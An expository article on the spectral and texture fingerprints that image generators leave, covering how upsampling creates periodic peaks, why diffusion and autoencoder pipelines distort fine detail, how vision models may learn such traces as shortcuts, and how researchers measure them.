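# Spectral and Texture Fingerprints of Image Generators as Shortcuts for Models Trained on Generated Images

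## Image frequencies, generators and learned shortcuts

An image generator is a trained model that produces images or video. Developers use generated images to train other vision models because a generator can supply datasets of almost any size, costs less than collecting and labelling photographs, and avoids some privacy and legal problems (Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues, *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, 2023). Generators also leave fingerprints, or traces, which are statistical regularities in their images that real camera images lack. Many are too faint for a person to notice. A model trained on generated images could come to depend on such a trace and then fail on camera images. It is difficult to establish whether models do this, and understanding the evidence requires some signal theory and a rough idea of how generators make pixels.

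### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. In an eight-by-eight-pixel greyscale image whose columns alternate between white and black, the brightness completes a cycle every two pixels, or four cycles across the width. No finer pattern fits on this grid, because a cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. This maximum frequency, in cycles per image, is half the number of pixels along a side and is called the Nyquist frequency.

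The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of such waves, at every frequency the grid allows and at many orientations. For an image of $W$ columns and $H$ rows whose brightness at column $x$ and row $y$ is $b(x,y)$, with the normalisation that Jo and Bengio (2017) use in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, it is

$$B(k,l) = (WH)^{-1/2} \sum_{x,\,y} b(x,y)\, \exp\!\left(-2\pi i \left(\tfrac{kx}{W} + \tfrac{ly}{H}\right)\right)$$

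where the sum runs over all pixels, $k$ counts cycles across the image and $l$ counts cycles down it. The squared magnitude of $B(k,l)$ is the power at that frequency, and the array of all these values is the power spectrum. With white as 1 and black as 0, the striped image has only two entries that differ from zero: the average brightness at (0, 0) and the stripes at (4, 0), each with a power of 16. Researchers often reduce the spectrum further to a single curve. This radial average, which *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) defines in the usual way, is the mean power of all entries at the same rounded distance from zero frequency, whatever their orientation.

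*Everything at Every Scale* (2026) reports that the power spectrum of photographs, averaged over a dataset, falls with frequency $k$ at a rate close to $k^{-2}$ across a wide range, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Jo and Bengio give the exponent a small correction that varies with the type of image. *Frequency-Guided Posterior Sampling for Diffusion-Based Image Restoration* (2024) attributes the power law to natural scenes being mostly smooth with occasional sharp edges, and to similar structures recurring in them at different sizes. Individual photographs deviate from the average, since a picture of gravel, for example, has far more fine detail than a picture of fog.

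Because photographs have so little power at high frequencies, a pattern that nobody can see may still show clearly in a spectrum. An idealised grey photograph might have 256 by 256 pixels, brightness values from 0 to 255, a standard deviation of 50 and an exact inverse-square spectrum. Making every even column one level brighter and every odd column one level darker adds stripes that the eye will miss. But all their energy is at one frequency, where it is roughly 200 times the photograph's expected power. The radial average mostly hides the stripes because it averages that one entry with some 800 others at the same distance from zero frequency, so the curve rises there by only about a quarter.

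Spectral peaks and high-frequency mismatches require different measurements. A spectral peak is an isolated excess of energy at one spatial frequency, produced by a pattern that repeats every few pixels, and it stands out best in the full two-dimensional spectrum. A high-frequency mismatch is too much or too little energy in the finest detail of an image, compared with real photographs, and the radial curve is well suited to measuring it.

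### How generators produce pixels

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns through what Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, calls an adversarial game. One network, the generator, produces images, a second network learns to tell them from real ones, and training adjusts each in response to the other. The generator typically starts from a list of a few hundred random numbers, turns it into a small grid, often 4 by 4 with many channels, and repeatedly doubles the grid's height and width. Convolutions (small filters that slide over the grid) refine the result of each doubling. Six doublings take a 4 by 4 grid to an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

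Developers train a diffusion model by mixing real images with random noise in varying proportions and having the network estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. In a pixel-space diffusion model, the starting array is already the size of the image. Enlargement happens inside the network, which at every step commonly shrinks the array to combine information from distant regions and then expands it. Random noise has equal power at all frequencies, while an image has less power at higher frequencies, so added noise obscures the finest detail first. If the image's power falls with the inverse square of frequency, doubling the noise amplitude halves the highest frequency at which the image is stronger than the noise. Generation reverses this process and runs roughly from coarse to fine detail, as *DCTdiff*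 (2024) describes.

A latent diffusion model runs the same process on a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and uses a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), to convert between latents and pixels. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image. Developers train the two together to minimise the reconstruction error, with an extra term that keeps the latents close to a simple random distribution. In a common configuration, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 latent with four channels. The diffusion model generates a latent of that size and the decoder enlarges it eightfold in each direction, so the decoder produces most of the finest detail. Shirvani points out that plain VAEs tend to produce blurry images, because minimising squared error pulls pixels towards their average. Practical systems add other training terms to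 sharpen the result. The coarse-to-fine order also applies to latents, whose power also falls steeply with frequency according to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026).

Researchers can also pass a real photograph through the encoder and then the decoder, without diffusion. This VAE round trip is convenient for experiments because it adds the decoder's traces while nearly preserving the photograph's content. All three designs enlarge small arrays at some stage, and this enlargement is a main source of repeating patterns.

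### Shortcut learning and texture bias

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with the same arrangement, but can only guess when position no longer predicts category, because it learned location instead of shape. Since the shortcut also works on test data drawn like the training data, only a test set that differs systematically from the training data can distinguish it from the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its filters treat all positions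 alike.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* why a network may stop at a shortcut even when the shape is also in the image. In their account, once a classifier fits most of its training examples confidently with a spurious feature, the loss on those examples flattens, and little gradient remains to push the network towards the features that matter. The network then overfits the minority of examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

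Texture is the best-known candidate for such a feature in image recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, such as fur or many bottles side by side. Texture bias is the tendency to classify an object by its texture rather than its shape. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. After training on a version of ImageNet repainted in random artistic styles, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time, so a good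 deal of the bias came from the training data.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the conflicting images favour the texture answer by spreading the texture over the whole background, and that a preference between two clashing cues is a poor measure of reliance on either. When they suppressed one cue at a time, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture smoothed away, but only 28% with local shape scrambled. A modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62%. However, at nearly the same settings, their smoothing filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place, so the 80% may understate how much texture matters. Architecture and scale also affect the balance between shape and texture. Benarous and colleagues cite a shape preference of about 87% for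 a very large vision transformer, a type of network that compares all patches of an image with one another.

The dispute matters less for generator traces, because a trace is a local pattern and in both accounts older CNNs rely heavily on local information. Neither experiment tests whether a network will pick up a pattern much fainter than the texture of elephant skin.

### Statistics that people do not see

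Jo and Bengio compared three versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One was the original, one lacked the highest frequencies, and one lacked about a tenth of all frequencies, chosen at random but the same for every image. People could still recognise the objects in all three. A 200-layer network trained on the originals had an error rate of 5.22% on original test images and 23.37% on images without high frequencies. For one trained on the randomly filtered images, the error rate rose from 5.9% to 34.19%, a gap of 28 points, and using 200 layers instead of 92 made almost no difference.

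Removing high frequencies also removes real information, but this loss explains only a small part of the errors, because a network trained on the low-frequency images misclassified only 7.07% of the same test set. The other networks evidently relied on fine detail that they didn't need. Jo and Bengio went further and concluded that such networks learn surface statistics instead of high-level concepts, but an accuracy gap is not enough to prove this.

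Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, use the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequencies that suffices for a network to recognise a class. They built artificial images in four classes, one of which contained only a single band of frequencies. The network learned that class first, whether the band was the lowest or the highest. Networks trained to fit continuous functions learn low frequencies first, but this tendency apparently need not protect classifiers from fine traces, at least when the high-frequency cue is as clean as it was in these images. On photographs, the team kept only the 5% of frequencies most important for zebras. A small CNN still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled about 12% of the other, similarly filtered images "zebra".

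Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search to all thousand ImageNet classes and found frequency shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers. In one extreme case, a small CNN recognised 66% of the full images of window screens, which are fine grids, but 94% of the same images when they were reduced to a few percent of their frequencies. The shortcuts helped on test sets that preserved texture and hurt on cartoons, paintings and similar renditions. Similarly, testing a model on images from the same generator that supplied its training images could hide its dependence on that generator's traces.

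### Three claims, and three ways for a trace to meet a label

"Detector" has two meanings in this field. A forensic detector is a classifier trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. An object detector finds and labels objects in an image, such as pedestrians in a street scene. A downstream model is any model trained on generated images for a task other than forensic detection, such as object detection.

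Evidence about a forensic detector is weak evidence about a downstream model, and vice versa. Spectral measurements can support the claim that generated images contain a trace. A successful forensic detector supports the claim that a network can learn to read the trace, provided the real and generated images do not differ in some trivial way such as file compression. Neither establishes that a downstream model uses the trace in its decisions, because a detector is trained to find traces and a downstream model's training may not reward finding them. Low synthetic-to-real accuracy, meaning low accuracy on real test images after training on generated ones, does not establish this either, because generated images also differ from photographs in content and variety. The most direct test is to change the trace while holding the content fixed and check whether the downstream model's output changes.

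How useful a trace is to a downstream model depends on how the trace relates to the labels. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) includes an early comparison of two such relationships, using handwritten digits with surface patterns added. In one condition the pattern did not depend on the digit, and in the other the digits 0 to 4 had one pattern and the digits 5 to 9 had another.

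If every training image carries the same trace, the trace cannot help a network predict the label, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense, although the network's filters may still adapt to it. Jo and Bengio's results are loosely analogous. Their randomly filtered training images all shared one artefact, and the 200-layer network's error rose only from 5.9% to 6.47% on test images without it. However, a dataset made entirely by generators can still contain a shortcut if different generators produced different classes.

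The generator's trace can predict an image's class when only some classes carry it. For example, a developer might have 100 photographs of a rare animal, add 900 generated images, and use only photographs for every other class. The rule "trace means rare animal" would then classify all 900 generated images correctly with no false positives, but miss all 100 photographs of the animal. Li and colleagues' account applies directly here: the 900 easy images soon stop contributing to the training signal, and the network can memorise the remaining 100.

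The trace may also cover only the labelled object, as when someone inserts a generated pedestrian into a real street photograph. The trace then marks the object's position as well as its class, because the background of each training image doesn't contain it. An object detector could score well on held-out images made the same way by drawing boxes around generated patches, whatever they depict.

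## Why generators leave periodic patterns and distorted fine detail

We can calculate by hand where in the spectrum enlargement will produce a repeating pattern, but the strength of the pattern depends on what the network has learned. High-frequency mismatches have several possible causes, and researchers disagree about which matter most.

### Zero insertion copies the spectrum

One way to double the length of a row of pixels is to put a zero after each value and then run a filter along the row to fill the gaps. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, prove what the zeros do to the spectrum. Let $x(n)$ be a row of $N$ values and $X(k)$ its discrete Fourier transform, without the normalising factor. The longer row has $2N$ values, and since the zeros add nothing to the sum, its transform is

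$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, \exp\!\left(-2\pi i\, \tfrac{k \cdot 2n}{2N}\right) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, \exp\!\left(-2\pi i\, \tfrac{kn}{N}\right)$$

For $k$ below $N$ this is $X(k)$. Adding $N$ to $k$ multiplies every term by $\exp(-2\pi i n)$, which equals 1, so $X'(k+N) = X'(k)$. The longer row's spectrum therefore contains the original spectrum twice.

The second copy begins at $k = N$, the Nyquist frequency of the longer row. Its first entry is a copy of $X(0)$, the average brightness, which is normally by far the largest entry in a photograph's spectrum. Enlargement therefore tends to produce an isolated peak, with weaker copies of the other low frequencies around it.

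Four pixels of equal brightness, 1, 1, 1, 1, have one nonzero entry in their spectrum, $X(0) = 4$. Zero insertion turns them into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which has two, $X'(0) = 4$ and $X'(4) = 4$. The filter must remove the new entry, which is the alternation between 1 and 0, and keep the average. The filter's list of weights is called its kernel. With the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), each output is the pixel's own value plus half of each neighbour's. Each 1 has zeros on both sides and stays at 1, while each 0 has ones on both sides, if the row wraps around at its ends, and becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the row is constant again. With the kernel (0.4, 1, 0.4), the zeros only rise to 0.8 and the row becomes 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and so on. This row has a mean of 0.9 and a ripple at the Nyquist frequency of 0.1 to either side, which is 11% of the mean.

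More generally, a kernel $(a, 1, a)$ multiplies a wave of frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by $1 + 2a\cos(2\pi f)$. It multiplies the average by $1 + 2a$ and the average's copy, at the Nyquist frequency, by $1 - 2a$, so only $a = 0.5$ removes that copy completely. Nothing in the architecture forces a learned weight to take exactly that value. Even $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$ does not fully remove the other copies. For example, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels in the enlarged row has a copy at 7/16 cycle per pixel, which this kernel leaves at 4% of the wave's strength.

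### Checkerboards and eight-pixel tiles

In an image, the network doubles both the rows and the columns. If it applies the filter (0.4, 1, 0.4) in each direction, a constant image turns into two-by-two tiles with 1 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.64 in the bottom row. These tiles repeat across the image and form the checkerboard-like pattern seen in many early GAN pictures. The spectrum has a peak at the horizontal Nyquist frequency and another at the vertical, each 11% of the mean, and a third of about 1% at the Nyquist frequency in both directions.

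A decoder that turns a 64 by 64 latent into a 512 by 512 image typically doubles the width and height three times. Three doublings of the one-dimensional example with the kernel (0.4, 1, 0.4) give the repeating sequence 1, 0.69, 0.72, 0.61, 0.8, 0.61, 0.72, 0.69. Later doublings stretch the ripples of earlier ones, so each doubling leaves ripples in a different part of the spectrum.

| Origin of the ripple | Frequency in cycles per pixel | Position in a 512-pixel image | Strength relative to the mean |
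|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1/8 | 64 | 11% |
| First doubling, copied by the third | 3/8 | 192 | 3% |
| Second doubling | 1/4 | 128 | 12% |
| Third doubling | 1/2 | 256 | 11% |

A different kernel would change the strengths but not the positions. A convolutional decoder applies the same weights to every cell of the latent, so shifting the latent by one cell shifts the image by eight pixels. Apart from effects at the borders, a constant latent can therefore only produce a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, whatever filters and nonlinear functions the decoder applies. Such a pattern contains only frequencies that are multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Actual latents vary from place to place, and the strength of the pattern varies with them, but the grid lines fall on the same pixel positions in every image. Averaging the spectra of many images makes the pattern easier to see.

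Measurements support this. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) found peaks at multiples of 1/4 in two latent diffusion models that enlarge fourfold, and at multiples of 1/8 in one that enlarges eightfold. But a pattern with a period of eight pixels could come from the decoder, the training photographs or both, because JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels. The paper also found that diffusion models trained on JPEG-compressed photographs of bedrooms had learned to reproduce the compression grid.

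### Transposed convolution and interpolation

Transposed convolution, also known as deconvolution, combines zero insertion and a learned filter in one operation. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) describe each point of the small image as painting a square in the larger one. When the kernel's width is not a multiple of the enlargement factor, these squares overlap unevenly. With a width of three and a factor of two, the output positions in a row alternately receive one and two contributions. If all three weights are equal, a constant row becomes 1, 2, 1, 2, and in two dimensions the largest values are four times the smallest.

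A kernel of width four avoids the uneven overlap because each output receives two contributions. But the ripple disappears only if the weights reaching even positions and those reaching odd positions have the same sum. Odena and colleagues point out that keeping this balance across many interacting channels restricts the filters a network can use, and that networks with uniform overlap often learn unbalanced kernels anyway.

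They also compared versions of the same GAN. With transposed convolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With transposed convolution only in the last layer, the two-pixel pattern remained, and with interpolation throughout they saw neither. The same differences appeared in the output of untrained networks, which is good evidence that the architecture, and not adversarial training, was the main cause.

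Interpolation fills the gaps with a fixed filter, and an ordinary learned convolution follows. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each pixel, is equivalent to zero insertion followed by the kernel (1, 1). Linear interpolation uses (0.5, 1, 0.5). Both keep a constant image constant, and the convolution that follows treats all positions alike. When the image varies, however, the fixed filters don't fully remove the copies of its frequencies. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves the copy of the 16-pixel wave at 20% of the wave's strength, compared with 4% for linear interpolation. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off, because a filter that removes too much at high frequencies blurs the image, which also makes it differ from real photographs.

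The nonlinear layers of a network can also recreate a peak that interpolation has removed. As an extreme case, suppose the values in a row are independent random numbers with a mean of zero. Linear interpolation keeps these values and inserts the average of each neighbouring pair between them. These averages have a standard deviation only 71% as large as that of the original values. If the row then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common operation that sets negative values to zero, the average output at each position is proportional to the standard deviation there. It therefore alternates between 17% above and 17% below the overall mean. The effect is smaller in trained networks, where neighbouring values are usually similar.

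A pattern can be invisible to the eye and still appear in an image's spectrum. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, found grid-like patterns in the average spectra of ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, three GANs that use interpolation. They then trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, one with nearest-neighbour interpolation, one with the standard bilinear method, and one with a wider, smoother filter. The patterns became weaker as the filter became wider.

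The enlargement method does not fully determine a generator's fingerprint. Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) note in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* that networks with the same architecture have different fingerprints if their training data differ. This is consistent with the derivation, which fixes the positions of the peaks but not their strengths, which depend on the learned weights. Training can also add patterns. Odena and colleagues found strong two-pixel patterns in a GAN whose generator had no built-in tendency to produce them. The first layer of its discriminator skipped every other position, and gradients passing back through such a layer have an uneven pattern. When that layer was an ordinary convolution instead, the patterns were very mild.

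### Spectral bias and small filters

Generated images can have either too much or too little high-frequency content compared with photographs. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reports that the power of generated images levels off at the highest frequencies, while that of photographs keeps falling, but that images from VAEs contain little fine detail. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) reports that diffusion models also tend to produce too little fine detail.

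The enlargement method can give a generator's output too much or too little high-frequency energy. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, trained a small autoencoder to halve the size of photographs and enlarge them again, with squared error as the only training loss. The output had far too much high-frequency energy with transposed convolution and too little with interpolation. Neither one nor three layers of learned three-by-three filters after the enlargement corrected these errors, even with an added loss that penalised the wrong spectrum, although such filters could in principle do so.

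Small filters have little control over individual frequencies. For example, the effect of the kernel $(a, 1, a)$ on the whole spectrum depends on the single number $a$, so changing $a$ to adjust one high frequency also changes the neighbouring ones. Wider kernels have more numbers to adjust, but an image with more pixels also has more frequencies. Ricker and colleagues list this limitation among the proposed explanations for mismatches in GANs, along with enlargement itself and a poor training signal from the opposing network, and say that there is no consensus.

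Another candidate is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. *DiffPR* (2025) credits Rahaman and colleagues with first measuring it, in ReLU networks. If training stops early, or the remaining error is too small to drive further learning, the network still gets the high frequencies wrong. Fourier features reduce the bias by giving the network waves of many frequencies as extra inputs. However, Rahaman's result concerns how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. A convolutional generator does not receive pixel positions as input, so the result applies to fine image detail only by analogy.

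Squared error also gives little weight to the finest detail, because little of the variance in photographs is at high frequencies. In a 256 by 256 image with an idealised inverse-square spectrum, the top quarter of the frequency range holds between 5 and 6% of the variance, leaving out the corners of the spectrum. A model that produced nothing in this range would have only a slightly higher training loss.

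### Noise and loss weighting in diffusion models

Diffusion models have a more specific problem with high frequencies. In the standard method, the image at noise step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is random noise with equal power at all frequencies, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the ratio of signal to noise at frequency $i$ as

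$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_i}{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$$

where $C_i$ is the variance of real images at that frequency. Since $C_i$ falls steeply as frequency rises, the noise overwhelms the finest detail not only first but also within few steps, and generation has equally few steps in which to restore it.

Each generation step draws from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, but the true distribution is close to a Gaussian only if the corresponding noising step added little noise compared with the signal. Falck and colleagues give a counterexample in which the original value is close to either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the noising step adds noise with a variance of 4. Given the noisy result, the true distribution of the original still has two separate peaks, near −1 and +1. A single Gaussian cannot represent both peaks and puts much of its probability between them, where the original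 almost never lies.

On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Jo and Bengio used, Falck and colleagues measured how far the true distribution departs from a Gaussian at the least noisy step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.018 for a high frequency, almost sixty times the 0.00031 for a low one. Both values are small, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

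They then changed the noise so that every frequency had the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step. The divergences became nearly equal, at 0.00013 and 0.00010. The new model did about as well as the standard one on common image benchmarks and produced better high frequencies. A simple classifier using only two summary statistics of the high frequencies could separate the standard model's images from real ones, but it performed poorly on the new model's images. At least part of the mismatch therefore comes from the choice of noise rather than diffusion itself.

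Ricker and colleagues attribute the deficit of high frequencies to the training loss, which they think favours images that look good over accurate fine detail. The usual loss is the squared error of the noise estimate, weighted equally across noise levels. An objective derived from the probability of the training images would give much more weight to the lowest noise levels, where the model determines the finest detail. According to *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026), high frequencies are complete only at the very end of generation, so few or no steps remain to correct an error in them. The two explanations are compatible, and equalising the noise doesn't show how much the weighting contributes.

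### The detail that an autoencoder discards

A latent diffusion model also loses detail in its autoencoder. A 64 by 64 latent with four channels holds one number for every 48 in a 512 by 512 colour image, so it cannot keep all the fine detail of an arbitrary photograph. The decoder has to fill in what is missing.

The detail a decoder fills in depends on its training loss. For example, the latent may record that a patch has fine stripes, but not whether the first stripe is light or dark. If both arrangements are equally common, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, a flat grey patch, and the stripes' energy disappears from the spectrum. Shirvani attributes the blur of plain VAEs to this averaging.

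An adversarial loss penalises the grey patch because real photographs of striped objects do not look like that. The decoder can lower its loss by producing stripes in either arrangement. This may give the right amount of high-frequency energy even when the stripes are in the wrong place, so an autoencoder can have a nearly correct spectrum and still replace a photograph's detail with something else. A VAE round trip therefore removes real detail and adds the decoder's pattern, and either change could cause a subsequent drop in accuracy.

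The latent also changes where the diffusion model's own errors appear in the image's spectrum. The finest wave that fits on a 64 by 64 latent grid has a period of two cells, or 16 pixels in the finished image. Too little energy at the latent's highest frequencies could therefore appear as an error at the image's middle frequencies. This correspondence is only rough, because the four channels also carry information about texture inside each cell.

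### Are the errors unavoidable?

In 2020, several groups described these errors as basic properties of generators. Frank and colleagues wrote of a "structural and fundamental problem" in how GANs produce images, and Durall and colleagues said the distortion did not depend on the architecture. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) gave counterexamples in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned that a generator's inner layers work on grids too coarse to hold the highest frequencies, so the last enlargement should cause most of the errors at those frequencies, and they changed only that step.

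The main tests used three GANs with the same architecture but different training losses, trained on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces. The last upsampling step used zero insertion, nearest-neighbour interpolation or bilinear interpolation, followed by filters that varied in width and number. All 15 runs with zero insertion had the high-frequency mismatch, but only 2 of the 24 runs with interpolation did. A forensic detector that relied on the highest frequencies was trained on images from the original GANs. It detected at least two thirds of the images from the modified versions with zero insertion, but less than half a percent of those from the versions with interpolation. Results on bedroom images were similar. In StarGAN, which edits existing pictures of faces, bilinear interpolation removed the mismatch but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not.

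Chandrasegaran and colleagues say that their change may not work everywhere. Still, their few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that the kind of mismatch they examined is inherent in convolutional generators. But they judged the spectra from radial averages, which mostly hide spectral peaks. Frank and colleagues found peaks in StyleGAN, which already used bilinear interpolation. The two results are compatible because a generator can have the right amount of energy at high frequencies and still concentrate some of it in a grid.

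The result is harder to reconcile with Durall and colleagues' autoencoder, in which interpolation left too little fine detail. That network had a single small filter after the enlargement and no adversarial loss. Most of the runs by Chandrasegaran and colleagues had wider filters, and the GANs among them had a discriminator that could penalise blur. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

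Durall and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a spectral loss that compares the radially averaged spectra of generated and real images. In their autoencoder, it greatly reduced the mismatch once three layers of five-by-five filters followed the enlargement, and they reported similar success in four GANs with the same three layers. According to Chandrasegaran and colleagues, however, the loss as implemented passes back no gradient from the difference between the spectra, so it cannot guide changes at particular frequencies and only rescales the rest of the loss. They also found that the published code uses nearest-neighbour interpolation with the three five-by-five layers, and that in their tests this arrangement was sufficient without the spectral loss. The success in the GANs is therefore weak evidence for the loss itself.

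*Focal Frequency Loss for Image Reconstruction and Synthesis* (2020) instead compares the full two-dimensional spectra, giving more weight to the frequencies at which each image's current error is largest. The weighting is needed because, with equal weights, the squared difference between two spectra equals the squared difference between the pixels up to a constant factor. A loss of this kind can register a peak that a radial average would dilute.

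Developers may have little reason to use such remedies. A common measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of generated and real images in a pretrained network, and lower scores are better. For one of the GANs in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' tests, the original scored 88.6, a version with nearest-neighbour interpolation and a five-by-five filter scored 87.5, and a version with zero insertion and a filter of the same size scored 69.1. A developer choosing by FID would have picked the zero-insertion version, even though its spectrum was distorted.

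Spectral peaks could also be avoided with balanced filters, but in practice they have persisted. Corvi and colleagues reported in 2023 that some recent generators had much weaker peaks, but they still found regular patterns when they measured how strongly pixels at fixed distances were correlated.

### Newer decoders and video

The derivation implies that other decoders can also leave peaks at multiples of $1/r$ cycle per pixel if they enlarge the latent by a factor of $r$ in each direction and use the same weights for every cell. For a factor of 16 and a 512-pixel image, these peaks are at positions 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 256. The number of doublings does not affect the positions, so a decoder that produces each block of 16 by 16 pixels in a single step can leave peaks at the same frequencies. Odena and colleagues discuss one such method, sub-pixel convolution, and consider it better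 than uneven overlap but still prone to learning artifacts. Decoders with interpolation and wide, smooth filters should have weaker peaks. More channels per latent cell should preserve more real detail without changing the period.

Video decoders that enlarge in time as well as space should produce similar patterns along the time axis. If a decoder turns each latent time step into four frames, a constant latent can produce a flicker that repeats every four frames, with energy at 1/4 and 1/2 cycle per frame. At 24 frames per second, this would be a faint pulsation at 6 and 12 cycles per second. It could change the brightness of the whole picture or make the spatial grid slightly stronger in some of the four frames than in others. A model that receives single frames could pick up only the spatial pattern, while a policy that receives several consecutive frames could in principle respond to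 the flicker too.

Compression in time should also remove detail. If the latent does not record the exact timing of a fast, small movement, such as leaves fluttering in the wind, squared error is again lowest for the average, which here is motion blur. An adversarial loss would tend to replace the blur with plausible movement that differs from the original. These are predictions from the arithmetic, not measurements. Testing them would require uncompressed output, because video compression also treats some frames differently at regular intervals.

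## Spectral measurements of generated images

A generator's architecture determines where spectral peaks can appear, so researchers know which frequencies to check. The peaks are hard to find in a single image because the image's content usually has far more power and varies from image to image. Researchers therefore remove most of the content from each image and average the residuals across many images.

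### Averaging residuals and spectra

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, used a method from camera forensics, where investigators link a photograph to a camera by the faint noise pattern of its sensor. A denoising filter $f$ estimates the content of each image $X_i$, and subtracting the estimate leaves a noise residual, $R_i = X_i - f(X_i)$. The method assumes that every residual is the sum of the same fingerprint $F$ and random noise that differs between images. The average of $N$ residuals then approximates the fingerprint:

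$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

The last step is a Fourier transform of this average, in which a repeating pattern appears as isolated bright points.

Averaging 1,000 residuals shrinks the random noise by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, and leaves the fingerprint unchanged. If the fingerprint has a tenth of the noise's amplitude at some frequency in one residual, it has about three times the noise's amplitude in the average.

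In 2023, Corvi and colleagues instead averaged the power spectra of the residuals. A power spectrum does not depend on where a pattern starts, so this method also finds traces whose position shifts between images. However, averaging no longer cancels the noise. The noise's average power remains, and only the fluctuations around it shrink, to about 3% of that average. The trace in the example would add 1% to the power, too little to distinguish from these fluctuations.

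They also computed the autocorrelation, which is the average product of the values of two pixels a fixed distance apart. It contains the same information as the power spectrum, but some repeating patterns are easier to see in it. For high-frequency mismatches, they used the radial average, again over 1,000 images per source. No denoiser removes all of the image content, so these results mean little without photographs processed the same way for comparison.

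### GANs and diffusion models up to 2023

In their 2022 comparison of ten generators, Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks in all the GANs, including two that combine a GAN-trained decoder with a transformer. The diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion also had strong peaks, but ADM and DALL-E 2 had much weaker ones. ADM and GLIDE both generate pixels without a VAE, so the lack of a VAE is not enough to explain weak peaks. A year later, the group examined 15 generators and found artifacts in all of them.

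In their 2023 study, Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's radial spectrum only with that of the photographs used to train it. This is necessary because spectra differ between real datasets. The power-law exponent is usually about 2, but *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* reports 2.45 for 100,000 images resized to 512 by 512 pixels.

The spectra of the photographs closely followed a power law, while those of most generators departed from it somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, usually with too little energy at middle frequencies. Some generators did match the real spectrum well on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. But those photographs had been interpolated, which removes fine detail, so the match may be due more to the photographs than to the generators.

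The team also averaged the spectrum by direction, in 16 steps, after removing the lowest frequencies. Photographs have most of their power in the horizontal and vertical directions. Generators reproduced detail along the diagonals especially poorly.

### Newer image generators

Images from newer generators still have spectral peaks. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) averaged the spectra of such images in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, including images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3. All three generators had strong peaks, each with its own pattern. Periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels in both directions are typical, and some generators also leave rings or ovals in the spectrum.

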